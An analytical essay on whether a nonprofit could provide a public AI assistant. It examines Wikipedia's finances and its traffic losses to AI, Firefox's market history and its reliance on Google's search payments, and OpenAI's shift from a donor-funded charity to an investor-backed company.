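The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs Wikipedia, spends about $208 million a year, including $114 million on salaries, according to a July opinion piece in The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers. Donations cover most of this. The foundation received $168 million in contributions in the year to June 2024, and its total revenue reached a record the following year, as The Signpost (2025) reported.

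The Wikimedia Foundation spends very little of its money on delivering pages. Its audited accounts (2023) list $3.1 million for internet hosting in the year to June 2023, against $101 million for salaries and benefits. Readers opened Wikipedia pages 1.9 trillion times between 2015 and 2025, according to a Pew Research count in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026). That is roughly 15 billion times a month, or about 58,000 page views per dollar of hosting. About 1.5 billion devices visited each month in 2024 (the foundation counts devices, not people), so hosting costs about a fifth of a cent per device per year, and the entire budget comes to about 14 cents. The hosting figure leaves out the servers and the engineers who maintain them, but even several times as much would be tiny. The foundation also doesn't pay anyone to write the articles.

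### The same circumstances applied to assistants

Wikipedia succeeded under five conditions: the work could be split into small pieces, volunteers already had the skills, any reader could fix errors, page views cost very little to serve, and rivals charged money. AI assistants differ on all five, to varying degrees.

Volunteers can write an encyclopedia a sentence at a time because the edits hardly depend on each other. But each step in training an AI model starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Engineers can make these exchanges less frequent, which allows distant machines to work together. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way on three continents in 2024, but the participants contributed servers full of data-center chips, which few volunteers have at home. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters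 and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fiftieth of what DeepSeek used for V3.

Schools teach people to look things up and summarize them, which is most of what Wikipedia needs. Very few people know how to design a training run for an AI assistant, but many more can judge its answers, especially in their own language or trade. Judging gets harder as assistants take on longer jobs, because a volunteer who can spot a wrong date in seconds may need an afternoon to check a long program.

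Correcting an assistant is harder too. One entry in Nature's test listed the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev as his parents' fourteenth child instead of their thirteenth. On Wikipedia, any reader can fix such a mistake in a minute for everyone who reads the article later. A model doesn't store the fact in a single place, and retraining it to change one answer can alter others. Errors are also harder to notice, because an assistant's answer usually has one reader, who asked because they didn't know, while thousands of people read the same Wikipedia article and any of them may spot a mistake. An assistant that looks things up in Wikipedia avoids part of this problem, since volunteers can correct the text it reads.

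The cost difference is large but not necessarily prohibitive. In the earlier serving-cost example, a short answer costs a twentieth of a cent, about 30 times as much as hosting a page view.

Price is probably the biggest obstacle to repeating Wikipedia's success, because commercial assistants also have free versions. Britannica's last printed sets cost $1,395, so a free encyclopedia with more mistakes was an easy choice for most families. A nonprofit can survive free competition, however. In 2008 Google opened Knol, a free collection of signed articles whose authors could share the advertising revenue, and closed it four years later. Google had plenty of money to spend on Knol, but Wikipedia already had seven years of articles and a community that kept them up to date. With assistants, the companies have the head start, and they also control many of the channels through which people find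 them. Google used to send people who wanted an encyclopedia article to Wikipedia, and it can now offer them its own assistant.

### What volunteers could still do

A volunteer project could avoid the hardest part by starting from an open-weight model and working on tasks that volunteers can divide among themselves. Evaluation is one such task. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Millions of votes made it one of the industry's most closely watched rankings, and its founders turned it into a company in 2025.

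Volunteers can also write training data. In 2024, the research arm of the company Cohere released Aya, a collection of some 204,000 questions and answers in 65 languages. About 3,000 people in 119 countries contributed to it. Volunteers for the Open Assistant project did similar work a year earlier. Smaller languages may gain the most, because a few hundred committed speakers can produce a lot of text that no company would pay for. Norwegian has only about five million speakers, yet volunteers have written almost 700,000 Wikipedia articles in it, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell* (2026).

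But companies can use this work too. An edit to Wikipedia improved Wikipedia but not Encarta, whereas anyone, including OpenAI and Google, can train on an open collection of Norwegian answers. That is fine if the goal is for Norwegians to have a good assistant, whoever makes it, but the collection doesn't give a public assistant any lead over commercial ones.

Simple chat would fit within a budget of Wikimedia's size. If 100 million people asked five questions a day, they would receive about as many answers in a year as Wikipedia gets page views. At a twentieth of a cent each, those answers would cost about $90 million, less than half of what the foundation spends. But if each answer needed the 5,000 input tokens assumed earlier, the tokens would add about $250 million at DeepSeek's price, before any discounts. A charity that kept half of a $208 million budget for staff and spent the rest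 on computing could then serve about 30 million daily users. That would still be a very large public service, provided that donors gave as much to a newcomer as they do to Wikipedia.

### What AI has done to Wikipedia

Wikipedia now competes with AI assistants trained partly on its articles. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year. It noticed the decline only after improving its detection of automated visitors, some of which it had counted as people. The foundation blamed AI answers and social media, where many younger people now look for information.

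Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, account for some of the loss. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper that found the summaries had reduced Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5 percent. Google disputes the measure. That loss is modest, but it adds to whatever Wikipedia loses to people who ask a chatbot instead of searching. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the decline in page views and the growth of bot traffic "a structural shift" and doesn't expect either to reverse.

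Automated traffic is expensive because programs that collect text for AI companies go through everything, including obscure pages that have to come from the foundation's main data centers. Human readers mostly open the same popular pages, and the foundation keeps copies of those on servers near them. In April 2025 the foundation said that bots made up about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. The bandwidth used for downloading images and video had grown by half since January 2024, mostly because of the AI companies' programs.

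AI has also made more work for the volunteers, who now have to check large amounts of machine-written text for errors. In August 2025, editors of the English edition adopted a rule that lets administrators delete obviously AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion.

Some AI companies now pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's service for businesses that want fast, reliable access in bulk. The service earned $8.3 million in 2024–25, up 148 percent in a year, and cost $4.4 million to run. The surplus would roughly cover the hosting bill, but the revenue was only 4 percent of the foundation's total. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among the customers. Its bargaining position is weak because the license lets anyone copy the articles for free, so companies are paying for convenience and can stop.

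The larger worry is that Wikipedia draws both its editors and its donors from its readers. Elisabet Carrera, who heads Wikimedia Norway, told a newspaper in July 2026 that AI search undermines its whole model. *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the foundation presented a strategy to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots at that month's Wikimania, the volunteers' annual conference. Donations held up through June 2025, when the published accounts end. *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a fundraising appeal in Britain in December 2026 drew anger online over the foundation's $328 million in reserves. The foundation replied that it needs continuing support for infrastructure, security and the cost of automated traffic. The reserves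 would cover about nineteen months of spending at the current rate.

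## Firefox: a nonprofit browser that won users and lost them

Wikipedia's main rivals charged money, but Firefox, a web browser that belongs to a nonprofit, has always had free competitors. It won almost a third of the market while its main rival was Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which came with every Windows computer, and lost most of that share after Google released Chrome. Firefox's history is therefore more relevant than Wikipedia's to a public assistant, which would also compete with free products from companies that control how people get online.

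### From Netscape's code to a third of the market

Netscape made the leading browser of the mid-1990s but could hardly charge for it once Microsoft was giving Internet Explorer away. In 1998 Netscape published its browser's source code and started the Mozilla project so that outside programmers could help. The developers decided to rewrite most of the code, and Mozilla 1.0 didn't come out until 2002, when Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of the market. In 2003 AOL, which had bought Netscape, cut its browser staff and gave $2 million to the new Mozilla Foundation to carry on the work.

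Firefox began as a side project of a few Mozilla programmers who wanted a browser smaller and faster than Mozilla's main product, which included a mail program and a web page editor. They released version 1.0 in November 2004. It opened several pages as tabs in one window, blocked pop-up ads and accepted add-ons. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, had no tabs, and Microsoft didn't release a successor until 2006. Attackers exploited Internet Explorer's security holes so often that in June 2004 the US government's computer emergency team listed switching browsers as one way to stay safe. Volunteers did much of Firefox's marketing, and about 10,000 people paid for a two-page advertisement in the New York Times.

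By 2009 Firefox had 30 percent of the worldwide browser market, according to data from the analytics company StatCounter cited in Search Engine Journal. In September 2026 it had 2.8 percent overall and 6.11 percent on desktop computers, according to TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which also uses StatCounter's data.

| StatCounter, worldwide | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
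| 2009 | 30% | about 3% |
| May 2012 | about 26% | 32% |
| September 2026, all devices | 2.8% | 66% |
| September 2026, desktop only | 6.1% | 65% |

StatCounter counts page views on websites that carry its tracking code. Ad blockers can stop that code from running, so StatCounter may undercount Firefox, although PiunikaWeb (2026) points out that people use ad blockers in other browsers too. The network company Cloudflare, which measures traffic differently, also found a small share for Firefox in the same month, 3.64 percent. According to PiunikaWeb, Mozilla's own counts of monthly users have been largely stable recently, which suggests that the steepest losses are over.

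### Why Chrome overtook it

Google released Chrome in September 2008. It ran JavaScript, the language of programs inside web pages, much faster than other browsers. It also ran tabs as separate processes, so one crashing page didn't take down the rest, and it updated itself without prompting the user. Chrome's market share rose from 8.6 to 19.4 percent in the year to May 2011, according to StatCounter. A year later it passed Internet Explorer, by 32.4 percent to 32.1 (Mangalindan 2012, *The browser wars are back!*). At that point Firefox still had about a quarter of the market. Chrome's early growth came mostly from people leaving Internet Explorer, many of whom might otherwise have gone to Firefox.

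Google advertised Chrome on its own home page, bought television commercials for it, and paid other software makers to include it in their installers. Mozilla could not match any of this. Firefox was also at a disadvantage on phones, because Android phones came with Google's browser and iPhones with Apple's Safari. Apple didn't let iPhone owners choose a different default browser until 2020. It also required every browser on the iPhone to use Safari's engine, the part that turns code into a visible page, so Mozilla couldn't compete there by offering a faster one.

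StatCounter's figures allow a rough comparison of these causes. Hardly anyone browsed on a phone in 2009, so Firefox's 30 percent was almost entirely a desktop share. On desktops it has since fallen by a factor of five, to 6.1 percent. The shift to phones accounts for the rest of the decline, from 6.1 to 2.8 percent, a factor of just over two. Firefox probably also lost some desktop users because of phones, since people who use Chrome on their phones get the same passwords and bookmarks if they use it on their computers. Still, preinstalled browsers can't be the main reason for the desktop losses, because Windows comes with Microsoft's browser and most Windows users installed Chrome anyway.

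Mozilla also made mistakes. Most Firefox users didn't get separate processes for web pages until 2016 or later, and the overhaul that made the browser roughly as fast as Chrome arrived in November 2017, nine years after Chrome's release. In the meantime, Mozilla spent several years on Firefox OS, an operating system for cheap phones. This was reasonable because Mozilla lacked a phone platform, but few people bought the phones and Mozilla gave up on them in 2015. Fortune (2024) mentions criticism that Mozilla did too little with its income from Google to set Firefox apart.

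Some former Mozilla managers put more of the blame on Google. Johnathan Nightingale, once a vice president there, wrote in 2019 that Google's websites had repeatedly malfunctioned in Firefox and that Google had called each case an accident. In 2018 another manager said that YouTube loaded five times more slowly in Firefox than in Chrome because its new design relied on an outdated interface that only Chrome supported. These accounts come from one side, and nobody has shown that Google caused these problems on purpose.

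Firefox most likely grew because its main rival was plainly worse, and stopped growing because Chrome, which was better funded, became better. Firefox's share kept falling after its 2017 overhaul, so matching Chrome's quality was not enough to win people back. A public assistant that took several years to catch up with ChatGPT might also fail to draw users away from it.

### Paid by a competitor

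The Mozilla Foundation is a charity, but its subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, has developed Firefox since 2005. Google pays the company to be the default search engine in Firefox, and the payment depends on the advertising revenue from users' searches. Most of the royalties in Mozilla's accounts come from this deal. Royalties rose from $323 million in 2014 to $510 million in 2022, according to the foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014* and its accounts for 2022. Firefox's market share shrank over the same period. In 2023, royalties made up about $495 million of Mozilla's total revenue of about $653 million.

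Mozilla usually says Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, so the royalties come to about $2.50 per user per year. At the illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would pay for about 14 short answers a day, or about one agent task a week. A browser costs far less to provide than an assistant because it runs on the user's own computer.

In May 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, described this dependence in court during Google's defense against the US government's search monopoly case. He testified that Firefox brings in about 90 percent of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85 percent of that comes from Google, according to *Firefox could be doomed without Google search deal, says executive*. These figures imply that Google supplies about 77 percent of Mozilla's revenue, close to the share in the 2023 accounts. The government had asked the court to ban Google from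 paying for default placement, and Mozilla called the proposed ban an "existential threat" in a brief. The danger to Mozilla was real, but Mozilla had grown out of resistance to Microsoft's browser monopoly and was now helping another monopolist keep its payments legal.

Mozilla had once tried another payer, making Yahoo the default search engine in the United States from 2014 to 2017, partly to support competition. Mozilla says users found Yahoo's results lacking, and that some switched back to Google while others left Firefox altogether. Mozilla had an interest in this account, which supported its position in court, but the account is plausible.

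The judge, Amit Mehta, had already ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its monopoly by paying for exclusive default placement. Google paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, nevertheless declined to ban the payments. He reasoned that browser and phone makers would probably keep Google as the default even without payment, because it was the best search engine. Google would then get the same placement for free, and small browser developers would lose their income. Mehta instead barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but did not make it sell Chrome. The final judgment, from December 2025, also limits default deals for search and AI apps to one year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025).

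Mozilla welcomed the ruling. In a critique published by Harvard's Kennedy School, Kimmelman objects that Mehta left in place the payments the court had found central to the monopoly. Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for browser competition, had argued that a ban could bankrupt Mozilla while taking less than one percent from Google's market share. Both arguments have merit. Most of the money goes to Apple and phone makers, and Mozilla's survival is a weak reason to let them keep it. An exemption for small browsers would answer part of the objection, but Mehta declined to consider a partial ban for lack of evidence (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

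The payments may still end. In July 2026 antitrust enforcers asked an appeals court to reverse the decision to allow them, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Mozilla warned in August that without the money it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported.

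Mozilla has savings of about $1.4 billion, almost three years of royalties. But for two decades its budget has depended on a company whose browser competes with Firefox. A nonprofit that takes chips or money from an AI company, as Ai2 does from Nvidia, accepts some of the same risk.

### How defaults work

Google pays so much for default placement because most people use the search engine already set on their device. To switch, they would have to know that another one exists, find the setting, and expect enough benefit to bother, and after a few weeks they would also have to break a habit.

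About half of all searches in the United States went through defaults covered by Google's contracts, and another 20 percent went through Chrome browsers that users had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default. These searches helped Google stay ahead because it learned from them which results people wanted and earned ad revenue that paid for the next round of contracts. In a week's sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Microsoft's Bing, so Bing had little chance to learn which results people wanted for rarer searches.

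The effect of the default is hard to separate from the quality of the product. Mehta found in the 2024 ruling that Bing handled about 80 percent of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, compared with about 6 percent overall. The default may not explain that whole gap, because people who dislike defaults have mostly left Edge, and those who remain are unusually likely to accept Bing as well.

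Regulators have tried to weaken defaults by making people choose. From 2010 Microsoft had to show European Windows users a menu of browsers. It accidentally left the menu out of a Windows update for about 14 months, and Mozilla estimated that Firefox lost six to nine million downloads as a result. Firefox had around 450 million users at the time, so the menu helped only slightly. Mehta refused to order such menus for search because nobody had shown that they increase competition.

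### Assistants that come with the device

Companies now distribute assistants the same way. Google puts Gemini on Android phones and AI answers at the top of its search results, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office. Yet OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 ChatGPT, which people had to seek out, had about 85 percent of the American market, while Gemini had 7 percent and Claude 3 percent.

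Built-in assistants can also have many users who rarely use them. Mehta cites Google's March 2025 estimates that Meta AI received a little over 200 million queries a day and ChatGPT 1.2 billion. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users that spring, so its average user asked something about once every five days. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users, who averaged more than two questions a day. That is more than ten times Meta AI's rate, though the comparison is rough because the user counts come from the companies and cover different periods.

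Copilot's early sales were modest too. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats among more than 450 million business subscribers to its office software, or about 3 percent. Copilot cost extra, though, so the low share reflects its price as much as its placement.

More recent figures suggest a larger role for defaults, but how large is unclear. Gemini grew rapidly over the past year, partly because of Android and partly because its models improved. Claude's app grew even faster without a phone or search engine to promote it, although from a far smaller base.

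Placement will probably matter more as assistants take on tasks. An assistant needs only a text box to answer questions, but to book appointments it needs access to a person's calendar, messages and other apps, and the maker of the operating system controls much of that access. Even preinstalled assistants don't all get the same treatment. Perplexity, an AI search company, arranged for Motorola to put its app on new phones, but the app isn't on the home screen and owners can't open it with a wake word.

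The one-year limit on Google's contracts gives rivals a regular chance to bid for these positions, but a nonprofit is unlikely to outbid OpenAI or Microsoft. Public bodies can reach users in other ways, such as through schools, libraries and government websites. South Korea is working with telecoms and messaging companies that already reach most of its residents.

### What Firefox changed

At its peak, Firefox had enough users to change how websites were built. In the early 2000s many websites worked properly only in Internet Explorer. An online shop can ignore a browser that 2 percent of its visitors use, but not one that 30 percent use, so as Firefox grew, web developers began to follow published standards that worked in any browser. Microsoft resumed browser development and added tabs in 2006. Chrome benefited too, because by 2008 most websites no longer depended on Internet Explorer.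 Mozilla says it succeeded by building an ecosystem in which openness thrived, not by becoming a significant player in the browser market. That account is convenient for an organization with under 3 percent of the market, and it leaves out how much Firefox's earlier share contributed to that openness.

Some of Mozilla's later achievements didn't depend on market share. Its staff helped found Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that has given websites free certificates since 2015. Websites need these certificates for encrypted connections, and many previously had to buy them. Mozilla also sponsored Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security bugs and is now used by Google and Microsoft. Both projects spread because they were free and useful to others, including Mozilla's competitors.

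Firefox's record on privacy is more mixed. It began blocking many tracking cookies by default in 2019, two years after Safari introduced similar protection. Google promised to remove such cookies from Chrome, then abandoned the plan in 2024. By then Firefox was too small to put much pressure on Google, which earns its money from advertising. A non-commercial assistant with few users could likewise produce tools and data that the whole industry adopts, but it would struggle to make OpenAI drop its ads.

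### Mozilla's move into AI

Mozilla is now directing its reserves toward AI. Those reserves, $1.4 billion, would have paid for less than two weeks of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so Mozilla cannot afford to train a frontier model. According to Mozilla's account of its 2024 reorganization, it closed side businesses, including a social network, partly to make room for AI products such as Llamafile, which packs a model and the software to run it into a single file. Its strategy paper, Mozilla (2025), sets two goals: AI that serves its public mission, and revenue from sources other than search. Since June 2026 a new nonprofit called Mozilla.org has overseen strategy and money for the whole group, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised on its creation.

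In Firefox, Mozilla mostly builds AI features on other developers' models. Its optional Smart Window summarizes pages, helps with research, groups tabs and keeps memories on the user's device, according to Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026). Many Firefox users don't want these features, and after they protested in December 2025 against plans to turn Firefox into an AI browser, Mozilla promised a switch that turns off all the AI features. It now lets people choose how much AI they see, according to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* (2026).

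In September 2026 Mozilla announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral. Mozilla (2026) argued in the announcement that companies now compete over which models people can reach as well as over which model is best. Firefox's history supports that view, which also suits Mozilla because it has a browser but no leading model. The deal drew criticism within days. Kontos (2026), in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, says the partnership's privacy policy deserves a warning. Kontos makes Waterfox, a rival browser based on Firefox's code, and objects to any browser that sends people's browsing data to outside companies.

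AI could also reduce the income that pays for Firefox. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in 2025 that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots. Mozilla earns money when Firefox users search with Google, so it may lose some revenue each time they ask a question in Smart Window instead.

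## OpenAI: a nonprofit laboratory that turned to investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit but raised money by offering investors a share of future profits, then built the most widely used assistant in the world. Mozilla, which also began as a nonprofit, has instead paid for Firefox mostly by selling the browser's default search position to Google. OpenAI is the closest case to a test of whether a nonprofit can pay for a leading assistant.

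### A billion pledged, $137 million received

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a charity that would do AI research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to Google's budget, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published after Musk sued it.

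The charity received $137 million in cash, about 14 percent of the announced sum. Less than a third of the cash came from Musk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also gave it computing credits and discounts worth at least $100 million, according to a December 2024 post in which OpenAI (2024) explained why it wanted a new structure.

Relying on donors also gave the largest donor, Musk, a lot of power. In autumn 2017 he withheld funding while negotiating for control of OpenAI, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. That November, Musk complained to Brockman that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash so far.

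### What the founders thought they needed

In February 2016 Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that large clusters of chips mattered less than good ideas. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Previously, extra chips had let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, which gave it little advantage, so a university could keep up with Google. New methods now let hundreds of chips work on a single experiment, so a big cluster could finish an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster that could compete had grown 10- to 100-fold.

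In July he proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2024) published these emails too, in another post about Musk.

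That summer the founders and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company. The talks collapsed in September because Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive's job. The others then tried to raise more donations. In November Brockman wrote in his notes, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), that the charity needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not speed it up. He also recorded Musk's warning that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard about the $10 billion.

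In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he had approached had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Musk left the board the next month. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### The capped-profit company

A charity has no owners, so it can't sell shares. It can borrow, as many nonprofit hospitals do, but lenders expect regular repayments and OpenAI had no revenue. So in March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which the charity controlled.

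Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it belonged to the charity. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. They invested a little over $100 million, so they could collect more than $10 billion before the charity got anything from their stakes. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI (2019) also told investors that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

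Microsoft invested $1 billion later in 2019 and in January 2023 announced a much larger investment, reportedly $10 billion. It also built the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models. Investors soon influenced what OpenAI made. According to the December 2024 post, by 2020 the company had to show that its technology could earn money before it could raise more, "so we built our first product". That product gave programmers paid access to OpenAI's models, and ChatGPT followed in November 2022. A laboratory funded by donations might have had no reason to build an assistant.

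### The board fires Altman

On November 17, 2023, the charity's board used its power over the company to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and within five days Altman was chief executive again. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

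Critics of OpenAI argue that employees were protecting their shares, since many were about to sell some in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI rejects this and says the staff acted out of dedication to the mission. The employees probably had both motives. The board had also explained its decision so poorly that employees with no shares might have rebelled too.

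Whatever the staff's motives, the board had the legal right to replace the chief executive but couldn't enforce its decision. The company's value lay largely in its researchers, who could leave, and Microsoft had the computers, the money and a license to the technology. A charity that owned its data center and paid ordinary salaries would have been harder to overrule, though it might not have attracted such researchers.

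### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the company into a public benefit corporation. Such a business sells ordinary shares, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation would run OpenAI, while the charity would hold shares and fund work in areas such as health and education. According to OpenAI's letter, many investors had turned it down because of its unusual structure, and the others had made their money conditional on changing it.

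The plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Former employees, nonprofits and labor leaders objected. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had to review the plan because they supervise charities. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft got about 27 percent. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported.

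The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main conditions. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't join the board. California obtained similar commitments and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

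These powers are real but strongest on safety. On other matters, presumably including whether the free plan carries ads, the directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The two boards also overlap heavily. Delaware required only that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, be off the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do so in 2023 but failed, so the attempt does little to weaken his point.

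The Foundation also gave up its right under the 2019 terms to everything above the investors' limits. All shareholders now share any growth in proportion to their holdings, so about three quarters of it goes to others however valuable the company becomes. Still, the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with a stake worth $167 billion on paper, more than the assets of any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, as much as the company spent every eleven hours.

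The example agent service would cost $910 million a year for ten million people, and one percent of the Foundation's stake would pay for almost two years of it. But the Foundation would have to sell shares in OpenAI to fund a competitor to ChatGPT. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

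### The lawsuit and the stock market

Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a business. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore dismissed the claims without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity (Fortune, 2026). That leaves the founders of other nonprofit laboratories with little guidance on how far they can go in turning them into businesses. Musk said he would appeal.

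In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing but said it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A listing would not by itself remove the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it would add many shareholders who, unlike the investors of 2019, never agreed to put the mission ahead of their returns.

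### Did the costs force the change?

OpenAI says it had no choice. By its account, better models required more compute every year, and the cost outgrew what donors would give. Investors would pay, but they wanted a return. OpenAI argues that if it had refused them, it would have fallen behind Google, lost its researchers and been unable to influence how AI developed. If this is right, any nonprofit that gets near the frontier has to change its structure or stop competing.

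The sums mostly support this argument.

| Year | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pledges announced | $1 billion |
| From 2015 | Cash donations received | $137 million |
| 2019 | First investors | over $100 million |
| 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion |
| 2023 | Microsoft | $10 billion (reported) |
| 2025 | SoftBank, final part of its investment | $22.5 billion |

Donors might have given somewhat more. Emails released in the lawsuit show that in 2017 Altman mentioned a possible $100 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, but that was only 1% of the $10 billion the founders expected to need. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, while the Gates Foundation, one of the largest in the world, spends about $9 billion a year on all its causes.

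But the costs came later than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI told California's attorney general in a letter that developing GPT-3, released in 2020, cost billions of dollars. That is hard to believe, since OpenAI had raised only about $1.3 billion by then, including donated computing. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what DeepSeek used for V3. Outsiders estimated that the run cost between about $5 million and $12 million. If experiments cost ten times as much as the run, the total was perhaps $55–130 million. A charity with OpenAI's donors could just about have paid for GPT-3, but not for what followed. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, nearly as much as all the cash donations, and OpenAI then had to run ChatGPT for hundreds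 of millions of people.

OpenAI was not short of money when it turned to investors. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that it had enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Some of that money may already have come from investors, because Altman had been discussing a first round since the spring. The founders also had their own reasons for seeking investors. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of financial return had driven their decisions in the negotiations. Two months later they ranked a benefit corporation above a well-funded nonprofit, although OpenAI says they would have accepted the nonprofit if it could have raised enough. OpenAI chose which of these documents to publish while defending itself in court, so the passages that weaken its case are more credible than those that help it.

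Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of the campaign against the restructuring, instead treats the 2019 company as a way to bring in outside capital while keeping the charity in charge, with safeguards to protect its mission. On this view, OpenAI needed investors but did not need to weaken those safeguards. The capped-profit company raised billions of dollars and launched ChatGPT, so the arrangement worked for several years.

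OpenAI had asked to issue ordinary shares and to end the charity's control. In 2025 the attorneys general accepted only the first change, and the investors still paid. SoftBank had made its last $22.5 billion conditional on the restructuring, and it approved the money days before the deal closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). So OpenAI did not need to end the charity's control to raise that money. However, investors may have tolerated nonprofit control because they had watched it fail in 2023 and no longer took it seriously.

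There is strong evidence that OpenAI needed outside capital to build and run ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that it had to loosen the charity's control over the business. The nonprofit kept legal control after investors came in, but the board lost the one time it used that control against the wishes of the staff and the largest investor.

OpenAI also helped create the costs it describes as unavoidable. ChatGPT's success prompted Google, Meta and others to spend far more on AI, which raised the cost of staying at the frontier for everyone. If OpenAI had remained a small charity, the frontier might have moved more slowly, or Google might have reached the same point a year or two later. Nobody can tell which, because no nonprofit has reached the frontier while refusing investors.

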